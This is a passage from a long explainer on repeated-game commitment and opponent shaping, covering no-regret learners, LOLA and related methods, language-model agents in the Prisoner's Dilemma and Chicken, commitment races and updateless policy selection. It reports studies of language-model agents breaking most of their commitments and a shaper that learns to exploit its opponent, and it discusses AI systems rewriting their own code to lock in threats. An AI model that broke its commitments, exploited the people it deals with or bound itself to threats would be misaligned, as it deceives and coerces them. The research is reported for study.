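The two standards are equivalent when the learner has only two actions. The learner could swap its first action for its second, its second for its first, or both, and the gain from swapping both is the sum of the gains from the two single swaps. If neither single swap would have gained much, swapping both wouldn't have either. A leader facing a no-regret learner can therefore average at most 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 3.5 in Chicken in the long run, and Bully's action achieves both. The learner that Arslantas and colleagues exploited also had two actions, but it wasn't guaranteed to keep its regret low.

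### When the leader doesn't know the learner

These results assume that the leader knows the learner's payoffs. In *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025) show that the leader can't, in general, discover them during play. They construct two games that differ only in the learner's payoffs. Whatever method the leader uses, some no-regret learner will keep the leader well below its Stackelberg value in one of these games. The learner can have little regret without behaving in ways that reveal its payoffs.

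The leader can succeed if it knows something about how the learner updates. Suppose the learner has two actions and always shifts towards the one that was better against the leader's last move. Each shift reveals which action the learner prefers. A leader with two actions can locate the mixture at which the learner's preference changes by testing different mixtures and repeatedly halving the range. It then commits to a mixture slightly to the safe side of that point. Zhang and colleagues give a similar method for learners with more actions, provided the leader knows their update formula. In both cases, the average payoff per round that the leader loses to the early experiments shrinks to zero as the game gets longer.

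Even a leader with full information may be unable to calculate its best plan. *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis, 2024) considers a learner that best-responds to the history of play. It proves that no efficient method can get arbitrarily close to the leader's highest total unless P = NP, that is, unless every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. But the proof relies on a difference of only one point over the whole game.

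Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, prove a much stronger result. Unless P = NP, no efficient method can always come within a certain fixed amount *per round* of the best plan against mean-based learners, including exponential weights with suitable learning rates. This holds even if the leader may randomise in every round and only has to match the best deterministic plan.

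The proof turns a hard puzzle about networks, choosing as many points as possible with no two linked, into a game. The leader spends some rounds activating a point and later collects a reward for it, much as the leader in the three-action example prepared the learner before profiting. Activating two linked points sets off an "alarm", a response from the learner that limits the reward.

The result concerns games with many actions, so it doesn't apply to the Prisoner's Dilemma or Chicken. It also doesn't apply to zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. In those games, the leader only has to best-respond to the learner's current mixed strategy in each round, and its total payoff will fall short of the best possible by at most the bound on the learner's regret.

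### Followers who remember old promises

A follower may hear the leader's commitment each round and still not fully trust it. Hebbar and Langbort (2024), in *Responding to Promises*, study a leader facing a series of followers of unknown types. Each follower responds to a weighted average of the leader's current and past commitments, like a voter who judges a politician by earlier promises as well as the latest one.

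With this kind of memory, opponents respond slowly to any change of policy. Suppose drivers in Chicken give equal weight to the leader's last ten commitments, and the leader has always swerved until now. They swerve only if the leader committed to going straight in more than half of those ten, so the leader has to make that commitment six times before anyone swerves. Bully would earn its usual payoff after that, but a leader that kept changing its rule would rarely see the full effect of any one rule.

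Hebbar and Langbort give the leader a method whose average payoff approaches that of the best fixed commitment. The total shortfall grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. The method relies on followers who choose better actions more often but not always. Their behaviour changes gradually as the average changes, whereas a strict best responder can switch abruptly. The method requires the leader to learn each follower's type after the round, and it takes a lot of computation.

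### Choosing how to learn is also a commitment

A learning algorithm fixes how a player will respond to everything its opponent does, so it is a reaction function for the repeated game. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2025) treats the learner as the player who commits. The opponent sees the algorithm and chooses the sequence of actions that maximizes its own payoff.

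They describe each algorithm by its menu, the set of long-run outcomes that an opponent can bring about by playing against it. All no-swap-regret algorithms have the same menu, and every other no-regret algorithm's menu includes all of those outcomes and may include more. They show how to find the best no-regret algorithm efficiently, even if the learner knows only how likely it is to face each type of opponent.

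In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a no-regret menu contains only outcomes in which the learner defects, so the opponent defects too and both get 1. In Chicken, the menu includes the outcome in which the learner swerves and the opponent goes straight. An opponent with the standard payoffs will choose that outcome, leaving the learner with 1.5. A player who commits to Godfather instead can get 3 from a patient opponent in either game, but incurs regret as the formula measures it.

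Littman and Stone note that a player may sometimes benefit from convincing a leader that it is too limited to be worth threatening. Q0 comes close to this in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because an extortionate leader gains little by threatening a player that can't respond to delayed punishment. The same limitation keeps Q0 from reaching mutual cooperation with Godfather. In Chicken, it doesn't protect Q0 from Bully, because swerving is the best immediate reply to a driver who always goes straight.

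## Learners that anticipate and shape each other

Godfather could teach a Q-learner with memory to cooperate, but Littman and Stone had to write its rule by hand. In opponent shaping, a learner works out for itself how to influence another learner. It predicts how its behaviour will change the opponent's next update, and adjusts that behaviour so that the update benefits the first learner.

### How one learner steers another

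The best-known method is Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, or LOLA, which Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. Suppose A's strategy depends on a number x and B's on a number y, such as each player's probability of cooperating. Write v(x, y) for A's expected payoff and u(x, y) for B's. A naive learner treats the other player as fixed and moves its own number in whichever direction raises its payoff. If B is naive, its next step is

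η × ∂u/∂y,

where ∂u/∂y is the rate at which B's payoff rises with y, and η sets the size of the step. A LOLA learner tries to raise the payoff it will get after B has taken this step. When η is small, it changes x in proportion to the sum of three terms:

| Term | Formula | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | ∂v/∂x | Raises A's payoff if B stays where it is |
| Anticipate | η × ∂u/∂y × ∂²v/∂x∂y | Adjusts for where B is about to move |
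| Shape | η × ∂v/∂y × ∂²u/∂x∂y | Changes B's step so that it helps A more |

In the shape term, ∂v/∂y is how much A gains when y rises, and ∂²u/∂x∂y is how much raising x strengthens B's incentive to raise y. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (Hutter, 2021) uses both the anticipate and shape terms, while Foerster and colleagues left out the anticipate term.

If the players can choose only how often to cooperate, shaping doesn't help in the Prisoner's Dilemma. With the standard payoffs, the three terms add up to −1 − y − η(3 − 2x). This is always negative, so A moves towards defection however large η is. B gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator and only 1 by defecting against a defector, so if A cooperated more, B would have a stronger reason to defect. To give B a reason to cooperate, A needs a strategy that responds to what B does.

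Foerster and colleagues repeated the Prisoner's Dilemma so that each learner could react to the previous round. Each learner chose five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible result of the previous round. The payoffs were T = 0, R = −1, P = −2 and S = −3. Two naive learners almost always defected, averaging −1.98 per round. Two LOLA learners averaged −1.06 and learned tit for tat 81% of the time.

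LOLA was also the better choice against either kind of opponent. Against a naive learner, LOLA earned −1.28, while another naive learner would have earned −1.99. Against a LOLA learner, LOLA earned −1.04 and a naive learner earned −1.54. Foerster and colleagues then tried a learner that predicted LOLA's updates instead of naive ones. It earned −1.17 against LOLA, less than LOLA's own −1.04, so the extra level of prediction did not help.

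Shaping can also teach a player to turn down bad offers. In Hutter's version of the ultimatum game, the proposer either splits $10 equally or keeps $8 and offers $2. A naive responder becomes steadily more willing to accept $2, because rejecting it leaves them with nothing. A LOLA responder can become less willing, because the proposer does better with an equal split if the responder accepts the $2 offer less than 5/8 of the time. The formula in Samin's post gives the same threshold.

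### Mutual prediction in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Hutter's main experiments concern games that the players play only once. Instead of responding to earlier rounds, each player can predict what the other will do against it. Four probabilities describe a player's strategy:

- how often it uses its prediction at all
- how often it cooperates when it doesn't
- how often it cooperates after predicting cooperation
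- how often it cooperates after predicting defection.

To predict player B, player A may have to predict B's prediction of A, and so on. Hutter requires each player to ignore its prediction with a probability of at least 0.001, so this chain of predictions always ends. One available strategy is Oesterheld's program, which usually copies the move it predicts.

The payoffs were T = 40, R = 30, P = 10 and S = 0. All four probabilities started near 50%, and the players updated them after each of 1,000 games. Hutter repeated this 100 times for each setting.

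When η was much smaller than their actual learning rate of 1, the players behaved like naive learners and always defected. When η was about 3, they almost always ended up cooperating. At higher values, mutual cooperation was still the most likely outcome but was less reliable.

The players learned something close to the mirror policy. Both nearly always cooperated after predicting cooperation. But with η at 1, their strategies differed. The player with the higher average payoff, 29.2, often defected when it ignored its prediction. The other player, which averaged 28.7, ignored its prediction more often and sometimes cooperated after predicting defection.

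Hutter gives a rough explanation for this. Suppose the opponent follows the mirror policy 99% of the time and acts at random otherwise. Unconditional cooperation then scores slightly higher than mirroring, because a mirror player who predicts a random defection will defect too, which can provoke further defection. Each player therefore has a reason to drift towards unconditional cooperation. If it drifts too far, the other player starts to exploit it, so the shape term pushes it back.

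Naive learners don't have this term. When Hutter started two of them close to the mirror policy, they cooperated at first, but cooperation began to break down after a few hundred updates. Two LOLA learners with the same starting point kept cooperating for all 1,000 updates.

### Why the same method fails in Chicken

For Chicken, Hutter set T = 40, R = 30, S = 0 and P = −30. Two naive learners always ended up with one swerving and the other going straight, for an average payoff of 20 each. Small differences in their starting points determined which one swerved.

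LOLA improved on this only slightly. At some intermediate values of η, mutual swerving was the most likely outcome, but one learner still often ended up yielding to the other. Hutter also tested Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS), a variant that weakens the shape term when it conflicts too strongly with the rest of the update. Two SOS learners with the same η did no better than naive ones.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player gets its opponent to cooperate by rewarding it for cooperating, and both players can do this at once. In Chicken, a player can get the other to swerve by going straight regardless, but this can't work for both. One SOS learner with η = 3 learned this tactic against another with η = 1. It stopped using its predictions and in effect committed to going straight, earning nearly 40 while its opponent earned almost nothing.

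If both players try this, they may crash. Suppose that x and y are the drivers' probabilities of swerving in the standard game, and that both drivers are currently going straight. A's three terms are then:

- naive: 0.5
- anticipate: −0.5η
- shape: −2.5η.

The naive term pushes A towards swerving, because A's payoff is 0.5 higher if it swerves alone than if it crashes. The other two terms push A towards going straight, because they account for B learning to swerve and for A's ability to encourage this. If η is greater than 1/6, A keeps going straight. B makes the same calculation, so they keep crashing.

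*COLA* (2022) calls LOLA learners "arrogant" because they update as if they could shape their opponents without having to adapt in return. They treat the opponent as naive, which is wrong when the opponent also uses LOLA.

In Hutter's experiments, crashes became a problem when η was large and the learners used the three-term formula, which is accurate only for small η. SOS was designed to prevent arrogance, but its learners crashed too. It limits only the shape term, and the anticipate term can cause a crash by itself. In the example above, this happens when η is greater than 1.

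### Looking further ahead than the opponent

A larger η amounts to looking several of the opponent's steps ahead. Hutter used the full calculation instead of the three-term formula to test whether this gives a player an advantage. The table shows the average payoffs of two LOLA learners, with A's first.

| A's η | B's η | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 28.8, 28.8 | 22.5, 22.5 |
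| 3 | 3 | 29.8, 29.8 | 21.2, 21.2 |
| 3 | 1 | 29.4, 29.6 | 33.0, 9.8 |
| 3 | 10 | 29.1, 28.7 | 39.4, 1.0 |
| 3 | 30 | 29.6, 29.6 | 38.8, 1.2 |
| 30 | 30 | 23.9, 23.9 | 19.7, 19.7 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, looking further ahead than the opponent gains a player almost nothing. In Chicken, a player with η = 3 beats both opponents who look less far ahead and opponents who look further ahead. Hutter suggests that a learner with a small η has too little influence, while one with a large η relies on a forecast that its opponent won't follow.

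Among the options Hutter tested, someone choosing a learner to play for them should therefore choose η = 3 in both games. If both sides do this, each gets nearly 30 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Chicken, each gets about 21, hardly more than with naive learners.

### Shaping language models

LOLA requires the opponent's strategy, or an estimate of it, and assumes the opponent learns by a particular method. Later methods learn from experience how to influence an opponent. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) adapted this approach to language models, using two copies of Gemma 2, a small open model from Google.

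Each copy chose an action by producing a single word or letter and was trained by reinforcement learning to earn more. The naive learner saw the result of the previous round and updated after every 20-round episode. The shaper updated only after five episodes, so it could learn how its behaviour affected the other copy's updates. The shaper also saw how often each outcome had occurred so far.

The Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs were T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, and the Chicken payoffs were T = 3, R = 2, S = 1 and P = −5. In the third game, matching pennies, one player wins 1 point from the other if their choices match and loses 1 if they differ. After training, each pair played 100 games of 20 rounds.

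| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Naive opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each on average | 2.98 | 1.01 |

In Chicken, the shaper stopped swerving early in training and the opponent learned to yield, as it would to Bully. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the shaper quickly reduced its cooperation, held it steady at a level that kept the opponent cooperating, and then slowly reduced it further.

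With these payoffs, no rule could earn a leader more than 3.67 from a true best responder. The shaper earned 3.96 because the naive learner had learned to cooperate when it would have done better to defect. These scores come from games played after training, so they don't show how long the exploitation would last if the naive learner kept learning.

To test whether the shaper succeeded just because it had more information, Garcia Segura and colleagues gave one of two naive learners a running count of the outcomes in each episode. The learners still defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Chicken, the better-informed player usually won at first, but it always lost when the researchers changed the words its opponent used for the two actions. The new words made the opponent more likely to go straight from the start.

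The same method can encourage cooperation if the shaper gains enough from it. When the researchers raised the shaper's own payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6, both players learned to cooperate, and the naive learner earned 2.86 instead of 1.

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained language models with a shaping method called Advantage Alignment. A move's advantage is how much better it turns out than the player could have expected. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes moves with a high advantage more common. Advantage Alignment adds another term:

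opponent's advantage from the move × the player's own recent advantages.

This produces a graded form of tit for tat, reinforcing moves that help the opponent when recent rounds have gone well for the player and moves that hurt the opponent when they have gone badly.

Ordinary reinforcement learning led several open models to defect in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and make greedy demands in two bargaining games. Models trained with Advantage Alignment cooperated but punished greedy opponents. Piche and colleagues then froze one of these models and trained a naive learner against it. The frozen model acted as a leader with a fixed reaction function, and the learner became more cooperative instead of exploiting it.

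### When shapers meet

Two fixed extortioners of the kind Press and Dyson discovered would both end up with the mutual defection payoff, because each is designed to gain more than the other. Extortioners that keep learning can do better. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma games. Each network played half its games against another learning network and half against a random fixed strategy, and had to work out which kind of opponent it faced from that opponent's moves.

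Cooperation developed in three steps, which the researchers also reproduced separately:

1. Playing many different opponents taught a network to find the best response within a single game.
2. A second network learned to extort the first, because a player who quickly best-responds will give in to extortion.
3. When two extortioners played each other, each made cooperation more rewarding for the other, and further training led both to cooperate.

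The networks ended up defecting if they trained only against each other or were given their opponent's identity. In either case, they didn't need to learn to adapt during a game, so an opponent had less to shape.

*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared many shaping methods in both the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken. The paper's own method, DUOS, trains a network to decide how a player should update its strategy after each 20-round match. The network receives the player's own payoffs and both players' past moves, but not the opponent's strategy or payoffs.

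In the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the standard payoffs, DUOS had the highest average score of nine methods, 2.18 per round. It earned 3.96 against a naive learner, which earned 0.90. By the end of 50 matches, the naive learner was cooperating in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%. When DUOS used its final strategy from the first match, the naive learner cooperated only 14.1% of the time. DUOS therefore succeeded by changing its behaviour over time, and committing to its final strategy in advance would not have worked.

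DUOS also cooperated with copies of itself, earning 2.93. It had played copies of itself in training, and for those games Lee and colleagues rewarded both players according to their average payoff, which favours cooperation.

The results in Chicken were much worse. The payoffs were T = 4, R = 3, S = 1 and P = 0. DUOS used the update rule it had learned in the Prisoner's Dilemma, while M-FOS and SHAPER, two earlier methods, had trained in Chicken against naive learners. The table shows the row player's payoff.

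| | Against a naive learner | Against M-FOS | Against SHAPER | Against DUOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **M-FOS** | 3.91 | – | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| **SHAPER** | 3.92 | 0.26 | – | 0.27 |
| **DUOS** | 3.51 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 2.92 |
| **Naive learner** | – | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.74 |

M-FOS and SHAPER exploited naive learners almost completely but mostly crashed when they played each other or DUOS. In the full tournament of seven methods, the naive learner came second with an average of 1.53. It did better than SHAPER (1.35) and M-FOS (1.34) because it gave way to opponents that didn't. Lee and colleagues suggest that M-FOS and SHAPER learned mainly to exploit because they trained only against naive opponents.

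Newer methods may change what a learner tries to influence. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026), for example, targets the opponent's beliefs instead of how it updates its strategy. Influencing beliefs doesn't remove the conflict in Chicken, where each driver wants to convince the other that it will go straight.

### Commitments that bind only if everyone agrees

Learners can avoid some of these problems if they can make binding agreements. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, each round has three stages:

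1. Each player proposes an action for itself.
2. Each player sees all the proposals and decides whether to commit to them.
3. If everyone commits, they must carry out their proposals. Otherwise, each player chooses freely.

A player who proposes cooperation takes no risk, because it can refuse to commit if the other proposes defection. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, since a player gains nothing by committing if it expects the other to refuse.

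The players learn what to propose, when to commit and how to act without an agreement. Like a shaper, each player considers how its proposals will affect the other's decision to commit. In one version, training also penalises proposals that would leave any player worse off than no agreement would, which helps the players find agreements that benefit everyone.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players learned to propose and commit to mutual cooperation, but still defected when they had no agreement. Players using ordinary reinforcement learning defected, as did players who could offer each other payments. The next best method used a mediator trained to maximise the players' total payoff.

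The trained players also rejected any proposal to cooperate with a defector, so a player who always defected couldn't exploit them. They did, however, accept proposals in which they would defect while the other player cooperated.

The method also worked in a game with more steps, where two players start at opposite ends of a row of squares. For each square a player moves towards the other's end, that player gains 1 point per round and the other loses 2. The players learned to stay near their own ends. In a public goods game, where players choose whether to contribute to a shared fund, groups of two to ten reached agreement more than 99% of the time.

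Some conflicts require agreements that cover several rounds. In one of the games, both players get 0 if they make the same choice; otherwise, the one who gives way loses 1 point and the other gains 2, so no agreement about a single round can benefit both. When the players could commit to several rounds at once, they learned to take turns giving way, which earns each an average of 0.5 points per round.

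The players can rely on these agreements only because the game enforces them. *When Agents Lie* (2026) measured how often language models broke commitments that they were free to break. Agents using a Llama model broke about 98% of their commitments in a game about splitting a restaurant bill, but about 10% in one about sharing a common resource. Agents using a GPT model broke 97% in the first round of a public goods game and 5% in the tenth.

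Chicken would be a harder test of voluntary commitment than the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players expect a payoff of 1 without an agreement, so both prefer an agreement that gives them 3. In Chicken, a driver who thinks the other will yield expects 3.5 without an agreement, so that driver has no reason to accept mutual swerving.

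## When both players try to commit first

A driver who expects the other to yield has good reason to throw out the steering wheel. If both drivers do this, they crash. *Confusions re* treats this as a basic weakness of policy selection, which assumes that one player commits first and the other responds.

Appel considers two repairs. A player could work out which step its opponent is on and go one step higher, but two identical players who tried this would loop. Alternatively, each player could have a strategy for two neighbouring steps. The result could then be calculated with either A or B leading, and the two calculations might give different results. In Chicken, for example, the player who isn't leading swerves.

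### The risk of committing blind

Suppose each driver decides in secret whether to throw out the wheel, and then sees what the other has done. A driver who still has a wheel swerves for one who doesn't. If both still have their wheels, they play the equilibrium in which each goes straight half the time and expects 2.25. Let c be the chance that the opponent commits. A driver then expects

- from committing: cP + (1 − c)T = 3.5 − 2.5c
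- from not committing: cS + (1 − c) × 2.25 = 2.25 − 0.75c

so committing pays as long as c is below 5/7, or about 71%. If a crash is worth −10, two uncommitted drivers each go straight only one time in 24 and expect about 2.94. Committing then pays only if c is below about 5%.

These thresholds also show how often the drivers will commit. When the two drivers behave alike, c settles at the threshold, because both would want to commit if c were lower and neither would if it were higher.

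| Value of a crash | Chance that each driver commits | Chance of a crash without commitment | Chance of a crash with it | Average payoff without commitment | Average payoff with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 25% | 53% | 2.25 | 1.71 |
| −10 | 4.7% | 0.17% | 0.38% | 2.94 | 2.87 |

A driver who is the only one able to commit gets 3.5. When both can, the chance of a crash more than doubles and both drivers earn less than if neither could. There are also equilibria in which one driver always commits and the other never does, but the drivers still have to settle which of them commits.

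### Commitment races

The rules of this example require both drivers to commit at the same moment. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that best responders would put themselves in this position voluntarily. He calls them bullies and cowards because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and give in to credible threats themselves, however those threats came about. A best responder can therefore control players who commit after it but submits to those who committed before it, so it wants to commit as soon as possible.

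"Before" and "after" here refer to how much each player has learned about the other when it chooses, not to clock time. A driver who sees that the other car has no steering wheel will swerve and get 1.5. The same driver would have got 3.5 by committing without looking, if the other driver had looked first. Even thinking hard about the opponent can lower a player's payoff, because a good guess that the opponent has committed has the same effect as seeing it. Best responders therefore have a reason to commit while they still know very little.

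Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent players may fail to see the danger and choose safer commitments, because the pressure to be early pushes them to commit before they have thought enough to know which commitments are safe. The players would all gain if everyone took longer to think, but each gains by taking slightly less time than the others.

Even commitments meant for self-defence can conflict. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each rewrite themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other counts any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. The Nash solution maximises the product of the players' gains, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each player the same fraction of its maximum possible gain.

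The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions can differ a lot. Suppose A and B are dividing $100, and B can use at most $50. The Nash solution gives each of them $50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A twice as much as B, because the most A could get is $100 and the most B could get is $50. If A insists on its $66.67 and B on its $50, their claims total $116.67. Each sees its own claim as fair and the other's as bullying, and both have committed to fight.

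Costly fights over threats are fairly rare among people, but Kokotajlo thinks the problem could be worse for AI systems, because software can bind itself by changing its own code, while people find it hard to make an unbreakable commitment on a whim. For example, a friend of Kokotajlo's, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but she couldn't have carried out the threat. Kokotajlo isn't certain that commitment races are a serious problem, but considers the stakes high enough to study them.

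Putting on a blindfold is much like making a commitment, as Kokotajlo points out. A blindfolded driver will act on existing beliefs, and hopes that the other driver will see the blindfold and adapt. If both drivers wear blindfolds, neither has a reason to race to throw out the wheel, because the other won't see it. But they will still crash if each believes that the other will swerve.

### Whether capable players would reward the first to move

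Yudkowsky thinks commitment races happen only between players who respond foolishly to a committed opponent. A capable player would use the randomised refusals described earlier, which make greedy demands unprofitable however early the opponent commits to them. He finds it implausible that two highly intelligent players with full knowledge of each other would let whichever of them moved first take $9 out of $10. He had been equally suspicious of the claim that such players must defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. He grants that he hasn't derived a solution and has only described what one should look like.

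Kokotajlo largely agrees about players who reason this way, but doesn't count them as best responders. His worry is about players who do best-respond, as the standard theories of rational choice recommend. An AI system might be built on one of those theories, or might learn to best-respond in settings where it faces no opponents and doing so works well.

The two sides therefore disagree mainly about which opponents a player should expect, and in Chicken the best policy depends on those opponents. Suppose a leader can't tell followers apart. It can adopt the mirror policy, which earns 3 against every follower, or commit to going straight. Some followers always yield to that commitment, while the rest resist by yielding only some of the time.

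| How often resisters yield | Leader earns from a resister by going straight | Share of followers who must always yield for going straight to pay |
|---|---|---|
| 79% | 2.975 | 5% |
| 50% | 2.25 | 60% |
| Never | 1 | 80% |

Yielding just under 80% of the time is enough to deter a leader who knows it is facing a resister, but it deters an uninformed leader only if nearly all followers resist. Yielding less often can deter an uninformed leader even when fewer followers resist, but it causes more crashes when a leader goes straight anyway. Kokotajlo similarly argues that bullying wastes resources if enough opponents have defences against exploitation, and is optimistic on balance that advanced AI systems would have them.

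### Why a shared decision theory isn't enough

DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, argues that Yudkowsky's policy is a complete solution only if nearly everyone adopts it and agrees about what is fair, or if the opponent best-responds to it. A player who follows the policy has little reason to be sure that its opponent will best-respond. The player refuses to adapt to its opponent's commitments because it doesn't want to be exploited, and the opponent may refuse for the same reason.

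DiGiovanni doubts that all capable players would arrive at the same policy. Intelligent players tend to converge on the best method for problems posed by nature, because it is the same for all of them. But the best way to bargain depends on who else is bargaining, so players with different histories or expectations may settle on different methods. Even two players who follow the same decision theory may start from different beliefs, notice different evidence or model the situation differently, and no decision theory guarantees that their ideas of fairness will match.

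DiGiovanni also distinguishes this problem, a disagreement about which efficient outcome to reach, from the lack of trust that the mirror policy overcomes. Players can have such a disagreement even in the Prisoner's Dilemma once they can randomise. If A publishes a program that rewards cooperation 34% of the time and requires an exact copy, and B publishes one that favours B in the same way, the programs don't match and both players get 1.

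Yudkowsky also proposes a way to limit the damage. Each player starts with the outcome it considers fair and adds a series of fallback offers, each worse for itself and slightly worse for the other player. For example, the payoffs might start at 100 each, then fall to 98 for itself and 99 for the other player, then to 96 and 98. Unless the players' ideas of fairness are very far apart, the two series meet. Neither player gains by starting from a more selfish position, and the result is much better than a fight.

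DiGiovanni objects that a player may not want to take part in the procedure. Suppose A is confident that B will back down. If A accepts the procedure, B will know that a disagreement can no longer end in disaster, and may ask for more. A therefore does better by refusing. B could promise not to raise its demand, but this is hard for A to check, because it depends on what B would have demanded if A had refused.

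DiGiovanni still expects intelligent players to mostly avoid fights, partly because a fair demand is acceptable to a wider range of opponents than a greedy one. Fights are also easy to avoid in Chicken with the standard payoffs, since the players' positions are identical and mutual swerving is an obvious compromise. The argument that fights can happen is stronger in unequal situations like the division of $100.

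### Choosing a policy at an early stage of thought

If knowing too much about an opponent is a disadvantage, a player might choose its reaction function before it has learned very much and then keep to it. Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, gives a precise version of this idea. Suppose a player has time for n steps of thought before it must act. Its beliefs are vague at first and improve with each step. Demski's player works as follows:

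1. It thinks for f(n) steps, where f(n) is much smaller than n.
2. Using the beliefs it has at that point, it picks the policy with the highest expected payoff. A policy is a program that takes the player's later beliefs as input and returns an action.
3. It thinks for the full n steps.
4. It feeds its final beliefs into the policy and takes the resulting action.

The timing function f sets how early the player chooses its policy. Demski's example is the logarithm of n. With the natural logarithm, a player with a million steps available would choose after about 14. The player keeps what it learns afterwards, but the policy it has already chosen determines how that knowledge affects its action.

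This helps against a predictor that is weaker than the player. In the standard puzzle, a closed box contains $1,000,000 if the predictor expects the player to take only that box, and is empty otherwise. An open box contains $1,000. Suppose the predictor can think for only g(n) steps, fewer than the player's n, so the player has time to work out exactly what the predictor did. Whatever it finds, it can get another $1,000 by taking both boxes, so it takes both. The predictor expects this and leaves the closed box empty. Because the player can think for longer than the predictor, it gets $1,000 instead of $1,000,000.

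Policy selection avoids this if f(n) is sufficiently smaller than g(n). The predictor then has time to reproduce the player's choice of policy, so the policy affects the prediction. The player chooses to take only the closed box and gets $1,000,000. If the predictor fills the box whenever it is at least 95% sure that the player will take only that box, the player can take both boxes almost 5% of the time. Similarly, a leader in the Prisoner's Dilemma can reward cooperation only 34% of the time.

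In Chicken, the same method helps a predictor that would otherwise yield to a weaker opponent. The predictor decides early to go straight, so the opponent has time to foresee this and swerves.

For the Prisoner's Dilemma, Demski suggests a policy called NicerBot, which cooperates with a probability slightly higher than it expects from its opponent. If the margin is one percentage point, two NicerBots each keep going one point above the other until both always cooperate. Two players who only matched each other's probability could settle at any level, including zero.

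But NicerBot isn't a best response to itself. If its opponent cooperates 99% of the time, NicerBot still cooperates every time, so with the standard payoffs the opponent gets 3.02 and NicerBot gets 2.97. Demski thinks two players choosing policies in this way might hover near full cooperation, but doesn't prove it.

Policy selection also recreates the commitment race between equals. Suppose A chooses its policy after 1,000 steps of thought and B after 100. A has time to work out B's policy before choosing its own, so B leads. A would have done better to choose after 50 steps, but B could then choose after 20. Demski (2019), in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, describes this as "a race to make the most uninformed decision". Under updateless decision theory (UDT), a player chooses the policy that is best according to its initial beliefs and does not reconsider it later.

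The race to commit first also makes the players' task harder while leaving them less time for it. Choosing a whole policy is more complicated than choosing an action, and choosing a policy for responding to policies is more complicated still. Demski adds that players normally learn from experience which equilibrium they are in, but players who decide from their initial beliefs give up this information. They also can't assume that their initial beliefs are the same. DiGiovanni also notes that two updateless players who refuse to respond to each other's demands are again playing ordinary simultaneous Chicken.

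### The timing problem

Even against a single kind of opponent, the player needs to know when to choose. Its beliefs may be wild if it chooses too early, but if it waits too long, it will already have knowledge it would have preferred not to act on. Demski admits that the method gives no guidance on choosing f and calls it "a dirty trick".

In a comment on the post, Richard Ngo asks whether the player could add a still earlier stage that decides how the early stage should choose. Demski would rather draw on human intuitions about what a player should ignore, because ignoring too much and ignoring too little are both serious mistakes. Martín Soto, who has worked on the problem with Demski, objects that adding stages doesn't remove the trade-off. An earlier stage gives the player more protection from unwelcome knowledge, but it also means deciding with less knowledge overall. Soto thinks no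 timing can be right in general, because to know which information to ignore, a player must either have thought about that information already or be lucky in its initial beliefs.

Here is how the trade-off looks in Chicken. Suppose 40% of opponents are "rocks", who go straight whatever happens, and the other 60% best-respond to the player's policy. The player might consider three policies:

| Policy | Against best responders | Against rocks | Average |
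|---|---|---|---|
| Best-respond to the opponent's action | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Always go straight | 3.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Swerve for rocks and go straight otherwise | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

Using information about which opponents are rocks appears to gain the player 0.2. But it also gives best responders a reason to become rocks, since they would then get 3.5 instead of 1.5. If more than one in six of them do so, the player would have earned more by always going straight. Whether the player should use the information therefore depends on how many best responders will become rocks as a result, which it has to guess in advance.

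Yudkowsky replies to Soto that an updateless player has no need to fear information, because it can learn anything and still respond as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto accepts this description but says the difficulty remains, because the earlier self has to decide how the player's actions will depend on later information, and different starting beliefs will lead to different decisions. Letting a player learn everything and then decide what to use fails for a similar reason. If that decision depends on everything the player has learned, opponents can exploit it, and if it doesn't, the player is still relying on its early judgement.

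In practice, a player may not need a general answer. Kokotajlo suggests that a player could study bargaining in general for a long time before thinking in detail about what particular opponents have committed to. Soto agrees that some kinds of knowledge may turn out to be safe in most real situations, and that rules of thumb about which kinds are safe could make the problem much smaller.

### Commitments that can be withdrawn for a while

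A different approach is to change how commitments work. Suppose the players register their commitments on a shared system, and each commitment becomes binding only after a fixed delay. The system follows three rules:

1. Before the delay ends, each player sends in a sealed decision to keep or withdraw its commitment. The decision stays secret until the delay is over.
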